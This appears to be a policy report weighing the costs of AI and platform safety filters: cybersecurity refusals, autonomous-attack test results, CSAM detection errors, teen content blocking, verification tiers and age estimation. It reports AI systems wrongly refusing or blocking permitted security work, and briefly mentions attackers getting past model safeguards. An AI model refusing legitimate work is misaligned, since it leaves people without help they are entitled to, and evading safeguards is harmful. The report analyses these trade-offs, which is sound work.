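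A better-documented episode began on 9 July, when OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for Guardian, an automated reviewer that checks the agent's actions for harm. According to the blog, Guardian began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later and described the change in its release notes as "a prompting regression". Guardian is not mainly a filter on users, but they are still held up when it wrongly blocks an upload.

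A filter that changes suddenly may disrupt security professionals more than one that is strict but stable. In *Agentic Security* (2026), researchers who study automated penetration testing describe a component that wrote adversarial prompts for authorised tests. Midway through their project, it began refusing work it had done the week before, though they had changed no code. They attribute the refusals to a change in the provider's classifier, and now treat wrongful refusals as a "tax" that engineers have to design around.

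Some professionals have moved their work elsewhere. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, thinks refusals push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models such as GLM. In the same article, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains that defenders need exploits because it is almost impossible to confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

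Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said that his colleagues use local models to look for vulnerabilities and build exploits. He wants to keep their findings confidential because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars. He would presumably use local models even if cloud services never refused his requests, so over-blocking doesn't explain every move to an open model.

Hugging Face turned to GLM when commercial models wouldn't help it investigate a break-in, and the switch also kept its data and credentials in-house. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes the case as a first example of filters failing a defender, but notes that one company's account doesn't show that commercial models generally fail people who respond to attacks.

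### The models that attackers use

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run a whole attack and was originally designed for testing defences. One of these, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI says both criminals and state-backed groups use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

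The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models support the view that filters achieve little, since an attacker can run one without anybody's permission. The resellers, who sell access to commercial models illegally, suggest that filters do have some effect, because attackers would have less reason to pay for stolen or resold access if open models were just as good. But attackers may also be paying for convenience or to hide who they are, and the NCSC gives no figures for how many use each route.

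The agency also found that the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness and that their tools give them no ability they would otherwise lack. AI makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Stopping a model from finding rare and difficult flaws would have done little against attacks like these. Good security practice would have prevented most of them. A filter that stopped a model from running the whole attack might have done more, but only against attackers who depended on that model.

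Developers' threat reports describe the misuse that filters are meant to prevent. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted chose a filtered commercial product, so they evidently thought it was worth the effort to get past the safeguards. But a developer sees only the misuse it catches on its own service. It can't count attackers who use open models, and it usually can't tell whether a blocked attacker gave up or went to a competitor.

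### How far ahead the restricted models are

The strongest evidence that blocking matters comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weak path for models to find, and it followed many practices that security agencies recommend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

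| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the filters block rather than what an ordinary customer could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer, never succeeded. Astra passes the same test for the price of a hotel room, but an attacker limited to a model of Sol's ability would have failed.

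The same two generations perform similarly on other tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares them on short, self-contained challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks and Sol in 94%. The figures were 100% and 85% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% for avoiding detection. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's advantage seems to come more from combining many steps over a long attack than from any single step.

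Open models can already do many of the individual steps. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration. In *CyberDualEval*, DeepSeek's model wrote working exploits in 29 of 51 attempts across two groups of tasks. It succeeded in 43 of 51 when the researchers also gave it a proof of concept, a basic demonstration that the flaw is real. People often publish these along with the flaw.

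### When blocking buys time

Whether a block is worthwhile depends mostly on the gap between the restricted model and the best one an attacker can get elsewhere. Suppose 100 attackers try to use a restricted model. With its help half of them would break in, and with open models 30% would. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers prevents

100 × 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 18 break-ins.

If open models improve until 48% would succeed with them, the same filter prevents 1.8. It turns away just as many defenders as before.

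People who think open models are nearly as good should want most cyber filters loosened, and people who think the restricted models are far ahead should accept a good deal of over-blocking for a while. The protection lasts only until open models catch up, and its value depends partly on how much defenders fix in the meantime. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. A filter that also keeps defenders from using the best model wastes some of the time before open models catch up.

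Four figures would go a long way towards settling the dispute, and none of them is public.

| Missing figure | What it would show | What is public instead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cybersecurity blocks that stopped harmless work | How much the filter costs defenders | Average fallback rates, test scores and complaints |
| Open models' results on Zero Energy | How far behind they are on complete attacks | Results for three OpenAI models |
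| Share of AI-assisted attacks that used open, resold or jailbroken models | Whether attackers need the restricted ones | The NCSC's statement that they use open models and resellers |
| What people did after a block | Whether it stopped attackers or only moved them | Individual accounts |

AISI could produce the second fairly quickly, and it already plans to test models from other companies. The first and fourth depend on developers, who could at least review a sample of blocked requests and publish the results. The third is the hardest, because investigators who find an AI-run attack often can't tell which model ran it.

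Present evidence strongly supports blocking long, autonomous attacks on well-defended networks, where Astra succeeded and the model before it failed every time. The case is weak for blocking requests to explain malware, scan for known flaws or debug code that happens to contain the word "unsafe". The engineer's request for an exploit falls in between. If the flaw is already known and someone has published a demonstration, an open model could probably write the exploit, so refusing her would protect very few people. If she has found a new flaw in a hardened product, the restricted model may be the only one that can help, and an impostor would want it for the same reason.

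## What child protection filters block wrongly and what they miss

Open models weaken the case for some cybersecurity filters, but not for filters that block child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which no service may host. The useful evidence about CSAM filters is how often they wrongly flag innocent people, how much abuse they miss, and what police achieve with the reports. Filters that keep lawful material from minors are a different case, because their mistakes often keep children from information they need.

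### Error rates for known and new images

Some of the best public data on the errors of child protection filters comes from companies that scan private messages in the EU. The law that permits this scanning requires them to report their mistakes, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collected what they reported.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
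|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | A match with a known file that a human reviewer rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | A decision that Meta reversed after an appeal |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | An automatic flag on which moderators took no action |

The companies measured themselves using different methods, so the rows aren't comparable. Google's figure is the most informative about hash matching. In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 matches. Meta counted a mistake only if the user appealed and won. Users appealed about 5% of the 1.5 million items it acted on, so its true error rate could be much higher than 0.12%.

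Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, supplied the only figure for new images and grooming (an adult approaching a child for sexual purposes). Its error rate is much higher, as one would expect when no database of known files can help with either. The rate reflects grooming more than images, because grooming made up 3,742 of Yubo's 4,484 cases in 2024.

The error rates claimed for individual tools are far lower. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, makes at most one false match in 50 billion. The estimate comes from 2019 testimony by Hany Farid, who helped develop the tool. If that rate applies to each scanned file, Microsoft, which processed 9.6 billion items in 2024, should expect about one false match every five years. Yet Microsoft reported reversing decisions connected with 34 items.

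The estimate probably covers only mistakes in which two unrelated pictures have similar hashes. It can't cover lawful pictures that somebody put on the list. To prevent that, analysts at the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) check a file at least three times before sharing its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025.

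For new images, the Commission reports that Thorn's classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate", but the second figure doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. Its precision is 99% only if about a tenth of the images it scans are abusive. Microsoft identified CSAM in 0.00027% of the items it processed. If a billion items contained that share of CSAM, the classifier would make about 2,400 correct flags and a million wrong ones, so only about 1 flag in 400 would be right. A company scanning ordinary private photographs therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which will miss more abuse.

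None of the companies gave the Commission a miss rate. The rates OpenAI published for its own classifier remain a rare exception.

Human review catches many false flags, but not all. In 2024, Google reported 503 accounts for sending CSAM and restored 19 suspended accounts after appeals. The two counts may not cover the same cases, and Google may restore an account for reasons other than a false flag, such as a hacker having used it. Still, some of those 19 users had probably lost their accounts after a reviewer confirmed a false flag.

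### A father's photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom *The New York Times* identified only as Mark, noticed that his toddler had a painful swelling. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account, which Google disabled two days later. He lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which Google also provided.

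Kashmir Hill reported the case in August 2022. Google's classifier had flagged the pictures, a reviewer had confirmed the flag, and Google had reported Mark to NCMEC. Police in San Francisco searched his account data and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no sign of a medical problem in the photographs and had found another troubling video in the account. Hill also found a father in Texas who had not got his account back after police cleared him in a similar case.

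The classifier and the reviewer both made understandable mistakes, since they had the picture without the nurse's request. Google's later refusal is much harder to defend, because by then the people who had investigated the family had given it that context.

Google has since improved its appeals process by letting users explain the circumstances. In 2023 Hill wrote about Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother who lost her account after her young son uploaded a video of himself to YouTube. Google restored her account under the new process.

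Other companies have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had banned users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC about bans by Meta, and Meta restored three of the accounts after the BBC raised them with its press office. We can't infer the rate of wrongful bans from these complaints, because people who deserved their bans also complain. But users should be able to get an accusation this serious corrected without going to the press.

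### What police do with the reports

Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353, or 52%, were criminally relevant under German law, according to the *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A Bundestag paper (2025) gives 89,336 for 2023, just under half of that year's reports. In June 2026, the share was still only a little over half (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*).

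Meister calls the other half false reports, which is fair from the perspective of the people involved, but that share isn't the filters' error rate. American companies report suspected material under American law, and some of it may be legal in Germany. The German figures also don't separate hash matches from classifier flags or other users' complaints.

In Ireland in 2020, false positives made up only a small share of the referrals that police did not confirm as CSAM. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC that year. They confirmed 852 as CSAM and classed 471, about 11% of the total, as false positives, some of which showed children playing on a beach. The remaining two-thirds fell into neither category.

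A report can do harm even when nothing comes of it, because strangers may look at a family's private pictures and police may keep a file on someone they have cleared. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the German parliament, told Meister that such reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors, the people the system is supposed to protect.

Reports outnumber the cases that result from them. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the BKA said that it had passed about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities. That is about 8% of the number of reports, although several reports can concern the same suspect. He also said that 75% of leads currently result in a suspect being identified. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in a year when they received 10,918 reports.

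Nobody has good figures for how many children these cases rescue. The Commission asked each EU country how many it had identified, and the answers for 2024 measure such different things that adding them up would be pointless:

- Austria counted 6 children identified from NCMEC reports, out of 18,276 reports.
- Finland counted 1,045 and thought the real number was probably higher.
- Germany counted 19,344, but included cases with no connection to the internet.

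Austria's number comes closest to measuring how many children scanning rescues. It is surprisingly small, but scanning may also protect children it doesn't count. The children in the images often live in other countries, and an arrest for sharing images may stop someone who is abusing a child nobody has identified. According to the National Crime Agency, police work on online abuse in Britain has led to about 1,000 arrests and protected about 1,200 children a month. Company reports start many of these investigations, but the agency's figures also include other police work.

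The BDK, the German detectives' association, also says that a considerable share of investigations start with tips from companies' detection systems, mostly about material in private messages, email and cloud storage. It supports voluntary scanning but opposes making it compulsory.

Patrick Breyer, a longstanding campaigner against scanning, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission couldn't link scanning to convictions and admitted that it had too little data to judge whether the law was proportionate. The Commission nonetheless found "no indications" that the law was disproportionate. Breyer is right that this finding means little when the data that would supply such indications are missing, but the missing data aren't evidence that scanning fails either.

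### When the EU exception lapsed

The legal exception that allowed companies to scan private messages expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted in March against extending it. The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically, but they fell only slightly. Meister quotes the BKA as saying that it could not yet establish any concrete connection with the lapse.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, relying on other legal grounds such as their terms of service. Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary. The episode is some evidence on whether large companies need the exception, but since they had not planned to stop scanning, it is almost no evidence of what would happen if they did.

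In July the Parliament let the exception return. Opponents needed a majority of all members to stop it, so it passed even though more members voted against it than for it, as The Record's *Europe revives law allowing big tech to scan for CSAM* (2026) explains. In *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), EDRi takes some comfort from the new text's protection for encryption.

### What the rising counts measure

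NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Its staff passed on more than 53,000 of the reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

The totals count companies' reports, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to abuse. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), largely because Congress had made reporting compulsory. Totals can also fall while abuse continues. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services dropped from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide fall to end-to-end encryption, which prevents a service from reading messages in transit. An unknown part of that fall comes from abuse that filters missed.

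Hash matching is important partly because many reported files are duplicates. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Hash matching can identify the copies, leaving analysts more time for images that may show a child in danger now.

AI-generated material is growing quickly, but NCMEC's count of 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025 needs careful reading. About 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found possible CSAM in data for training AI models and supplied nothing that police could act on. Of the rest, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, used AI tools to make it or to alter abuse images, or tried to do so. Another 133,000 were too vague to classify.

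Companies recognise only some AI-generated child sexual abuse material as synthetic. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while companies had labelled about 11,000. The filters had not missed these files, since they reached NCMEC, but police rely on such labels when they decide which reports to investigate first. According to NCMEC, investigators identified more than 275 real victims of this material in 2024 and 2025.

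The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that finds and removes abuse images, confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports in 2025, up from 291,273 in 2024. HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* repeats the IWF's finding that AI-generated abuse videos increased by 26,385%. The percentage is so large because the IWF found only 13 such videos in 2024, but the roughly 3,440 it found in 2025 are alarming in themselves. A newly generated video has no earlier copy to match, so this growth makes classifiers more important for detecting new material, where their errors are hardest to measure.

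### A test of strict filters from 2002

Researchers studied filters for lawful material long before chatbots. In 2002 Caroline Richardson and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of the pornography filters used by schools, libraries and families. They imitated teenagers' web searches, sorted the results by hand, and tested seven filters at different settings on 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic ones.

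The first two columns of figures below are the study's averages. The last column is calculated from those averages, on the assumption that a teenager comes across equal numbers of health and pornographic sites.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked | Extra health sites blocked for each extra pornographic site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.4% | 87% | – |
| Middle | 5% | 90% | 1.2 |
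| Strictest | 24% | 91% | 19 |

The strictest setting blocked about 17 times as many health sites as the loosest, but hardly any more pornography. A school that chose the strictest setting over the middle one was in effect treating a missed pornographic site as about 19 times as bad as a blocked health site. The figure of 19 is approximate because the study rounded its percentages, but the pattern is clear. Few schools probably knew they were making this trade-off.

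Some of the blocked health sites met the filter's own criteria for blocking. The loosest setting targeted only pornography, but stricter ones added other categories, so the filter might block a page about drugs on purpose. This would still keep the page from a student looking for help with a drug problem.

The products also blocked some health topics more often than the averages suggest. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". These are subjects teenagers may be least willing to raise with an adult.

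The products are long obsolete, and modern classifiers interpret pages much better, but the study illustrates a general problem with wide safety margins. The first harmful items are easy to catch because they are distinctive. The last few resemble harmless material or have no signs of harm the filter can detect, so catching them means blocking a lot of other material too. Anyone proposing a wider margin should be able to say how much more harm it would stop, which may be very little.

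More recent filters still make mistakes about the same subjects. In January 2025 the newsletter *User Mag* found that Instagram had been hiding searches for hashtags such as #gay and #lesbian from teenagers as sensitive content. Meta called it an error and reversed it.

### What the UK children's duties hid

The children's duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect on 25 July 2025. Within days, people who had not proved their age lost access to a good deal of material unrelated to pornography. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that X and Reddit had restricted posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. X had also restricted a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs and a picture of Goya's painting *Saturn Devouring His Son*. Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that Reddit now required an age check for forums about periods,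 giving up smoking and sexual assault.

The Act asks services to protect children from depictions of serious violence, which include some war footage, so not all of this was over-blocking. But it doesn't ask them to hide a speech in Parliament or a forum where people help each other to stop smoking. Reddit often restricted whole forums, so a few explicit posts could block everything else in them. Adults could get past the restrictions if they were willing to prove their age, but a 15-year-old who had been assaulted could not.

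When Ofcom published its final codes for protecting children in April 2025, it accepted that some services might over-moderate and restrict content that the Online Safety Act doesn't require them to restrict. The main finding of its October 2026 review was about how many children had encountered something harmful. Without a similar survey of how many had looked for help and found it hidden, Ofcom can't tell whether a service has become safer or just shows children less content.

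### Chat services and teenage users

Tests of AI chat services have mostly looked for harmful answers that the filters miss, and have found many. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through the developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. That percentage is a poor guide to ChatGPT today because the developer interface lacks some of the consumer app's protections, and OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and rules for teenagers.

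A study in *JAMA Network Open* the same year tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenagers in crises such as suicidal thoughts or sexual assault. General assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion bots, which play a friend or partner. So a teenager's safety may depend more on which service they use than on fine adjustments to any one filter, and a teenager whom a general assistant refuses may well try a companion bot next.

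Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested four leading assistants in November 2025 and found that they handled explicit single messages about mental health fairly well but missed warning signs spread over longer, more realistic conversations.

There is much less evidence about refusals. In a study published in August 2025, RAND researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly, even when clinicians had judged the question very low-risk, such as a request for statistics. But the researchers didn't pose as teenagers. The Instagram hashtags and the 2002 study give reason to suspect that chat services also refuse teenagers' questions about sexual health or being gay, though neither tested a chatbot.

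The way researchers score models may be making this worse. *MinorBench* (2025), from a team in Singapore's government technology agency, scores models on how often they refuse 299 prompts it classes as unsuitable for children. A model that refused every question would get full marks. A better test would pair each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject, such as a request for self-harm instructions with a question about how people recover, and publish both refusal rates. A model that refused 95% of the harmful requests and 40% of the legitimate ones would do very well on *MinorBench*, but the better test would show that it blocks too much.

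### Comparing the two kinds of mistake

CSAM detection harms innocent families when it wrongly flags them and abused children when it misses the abuse. The Commission refused to judge scanning by the number of children rescued, because it considered a numerical standard inappropriate given the damage abuse does to a child's life. That is understandable, but every detection threshold implies a numerical standard, because it sets how many wrongful flags are accepted to avoid a miss.

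The best argument for flagging more material is that the harm from a false flag is easier to repair than the harm from missed abuse. A company can restore an account and police can close a file, but a child whose abuse continues for another year can't get that year back. On this view, society should tolerate more false flags and spend money on correcting them quickly.

Critics can answer that companies often don't correct false flags, as Mark found, and that false flags also harm abused children by taking up investigators' time. On this second argument, both errors harm children, so they can be roughly compared. If each of the 99,375 irrelevant German reports from 2024 took ten minutes to read, they would occupy about ten officers for a year. At an hour each, they would occupy about sixty. That would harm children whose cases have to wait, but getting 106,353 relevant reports seems to justify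 it.

The harm to families is therefore the stronger objection, and much of it comes from what companies do after a filter flags a picture. A company can block the picture while it checks, which does little harm to an innocent parent if the check is quick. Cutting off the parent's email and phone number is far less urgent, because it does nothing to protect a child once the company has blocked the picture and preserved the evidence. American law requires companies to report apparent CSAM, so they can't wait for certainty before reporting it. They could still let the user explain the context to a reviewer, and restore the account when police find no crime. These changes would put abused children at almost no extra risk, so the case for them doesn't depend on how one weighs a wrongful accusation against a missed case of abuse.

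When material is lawful, blocking it wrongly and allowing it wrongly can harm the same child, which makes the two mistakes easier to compare. People who favour strict filters can argue that a vulnerable teenager may act on one bad answer, while a teenager who gets no answer can still ask an adult or call a helpline. This is a strong argument for blocking instructions for self-harm. It is a much weaker argument for refusing to tell a 15-year-old how people recover, because some teenagers who ask an AI this have no adult they trust.

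## Whether a system can know who is asking

When the wording of a request doesn't show whether the user is an engineer or a thief, or a 15-year-old or an adult, a service can check the user and adjust its filter. The check covers identity and occupation in cybersecurity, but usually only age in child protection. A verified identity is better evidence than an unsupported claim of permission, which the 2024 models in the student competition seem to have treated as a warning sign.

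The cost rule shows what verification can achieve. Suppose 100,000 people ask for exploit code, of whom 2,000 are attackers and the rest are defenders. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Here the chance is 2%, so the filter blocks everyone. Suppose the developer then offers verification, which 80% of the defenders pass but only 5% of the attackers do.

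| Group | Defenders | Attackers | Chance that a request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the check | 98,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Verified | 78,400 | 100 | 0.13% |
| Not verified | 19,600 | 1,900 | 8.8% |

The filter can now help 78,400 defenders whom it used to refuse. The other 19,600 look more suspicious than before, because they share a group with nearly all the attackers. Suppose the developer later decides that a miss is only 19 times as bad as a wrongful block, which raises the threshold to 5%. The filter would then answer everyone if it had no verification, but with verification it would still block the people who couldn't pass.

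The 100 attackers who got through matter more as the help becomes more dangerous. If a miss were 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful block, as it might be for an attack on a power grid, the threshold would be 0.01%, and even the verified group would be too risky. This is a good reason to have several tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous work.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026 the programme had a single level of access. Anthropic then replaced it with three.

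| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
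| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so a verified engineer would switch to another model instead of getting a looser version of Fable.

To get Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. A company must supply its registration details. It must also confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days.

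Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof that the applicant does offensive security work. A penetration testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must name its leader, document the company's security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report.

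For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, and explain what they can't do with the Red Team tier. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators only need to defend their grid.

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request whose author states a malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have requests wrongly blocked while it refines its safeguards.

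The engineer's employer could get Defense Access within days. That tier covers confirming that a flaw is real, while the Red Team tier covers writing exploits. Her code does both, so she may not know which tier she needs until Claude refuses.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to one request changes with the level of access. The request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, software that many websites use. With standard safeguards, either the request was blocked or GPT-5.5 offered safer help, such as a program to check which version a site runs. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller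 group, also built the tools to do that.

The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue covers common defensive work and is open to individuals. Red covers penetration testing and similar work, and only organisations can apply. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, companies go through a business check by the identity-verification firm Persona and need separate approval for Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region.

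Anthropic's tiers differ in the tasks they allow on the same models. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models have looser safeguards. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol unless the customer has Red. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's newest Mythos model for approved defensive work, but can't get the same latitude on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because no classifier has to work out whether a task is defensive. But customers without Red can't get help from those models with plainly defensive tasks, such as analysing malware, if the standard filter blocks them.

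### Who is left out

A freelance penetration tester can get the lower tier from either company, but not the tier meant for penetration testing. If she set up a firm without accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, Anthropic would require a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A one-person firm with a good record could still qualify by another route, but a beginner has little chance of using her competitors' tools to build that record. OpenAI also turns away anyone under 18, including some talented teenagers who might otherwise learn legally.

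Anthropic requires participants in the programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, which is a problem for applicants who need strict confidentiality. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can avoid this for internal work, but a lone researcher who needs to keep an unpublished flaw secret can't.

Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes Private Safety Processing, a system meant to spot patterns of misuse across several requests without showing the content to staff. If the system works as intended, it removes much of the conflict between confidentiality and monitoring, at least for customers large enough to arrange such terms.

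Organisations can also get help without joining. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which approved security firms use the models on their customers' behalf. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to the wider effort, with priority for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The programme suits a small hospital with no security team, but it does much less for the freelancer, who may have to compete with the approved firms.

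People who qualify can lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026, several verified users reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that their Blue access had vanished. One had held it for more than a month, reapplied on OpenAI's instructions, and was told they were ineligible. Support said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that a technical fault removed the access, but affected users still have to reapply with no guarantee of approval. If someone fails the identity check, support won't explain the checks behind the result. The thread doesn't show how many people lost access, but OpenAI described the number as limited.

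### Working out a user's age

Services establish age in three main ways. **Age verification** uses a confirmed date of birth, for instance from a passport. **Age estimation** predicts age from physical or behavioural features, most often a face. **Age inference** uses indirect evidence, such as school year, transaction history or how someone uses a device, according to *Part E*, a report from the Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial. Users can easily lie when a service only asks them to type in their age, and Ofcom does not accept this method as effective.

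ChatGPT first estimates the user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain or information is missing, the user gets the under-18 safeguards. An adult wrongly treated as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie through Persona.

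This cautious default makes sense when mistakes can be corrected quickly, because an adult then loses a minute or two and a child keeps the protection. But an adult who won't send a photograph of their face stays restricted until the model changes its estimate. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many adults have to choose between sending a photograph and staying restricted.

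### How a buffer age works

Age estimation from faces has much better public data. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had results for 33 programs by August 2025. The test used photographs of people of known age, including some taken at immigration offices.

Services that must exclude under-18s usually set a buffer age above 18 to allow for errors in the age estimates. With a buffer of 25, anyone who looks 25 or older passes, and everyone else needs another check, such as an identity document. Even so, the programs wrongly passed between 1.9% and 52% of 17-year-olds, depending on the supplier.

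One of the better programs came from the company Regula. The table applies its published error rates to 1,000 people of each age from 14 to 20.

| | Buffer age 25 | Buffer age 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds who pass, out of 1,000 | 24 | 5 |
| All 14- to 17-year-olds who pass, out of 4,000 | 41 | 10 |
| Adults aged 18 to 20 who are stopped, out of 3,000 | 2,764 | 2,942 |

Raising the buffer from 25 to 28 stops 31 more children and 178 more young adults, or nearly six adults for each child. The actual number of additional adults stopped is higher, because the table leaves out everyone over 20. For example, a 26-year-old who looks her age passes with a buffer of 25 but not with one of 28.

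The second check determines whether the higher buffer is worthwhile. If most young adults can show a document in a few seconds and trust the company with it, stopping six of them to protect one child burdens them only modestly. If many have no suitable document, the service has in effect raised its minimum age for them.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups. With a buffer of 25, Regula's program passed about 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa and almost none of the 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. Webcam photographs tended to produce worse results than office portraits across all the programs, and many people check their age with a webcam or phone. However, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between groups were falling among the newest programs in May 2026.

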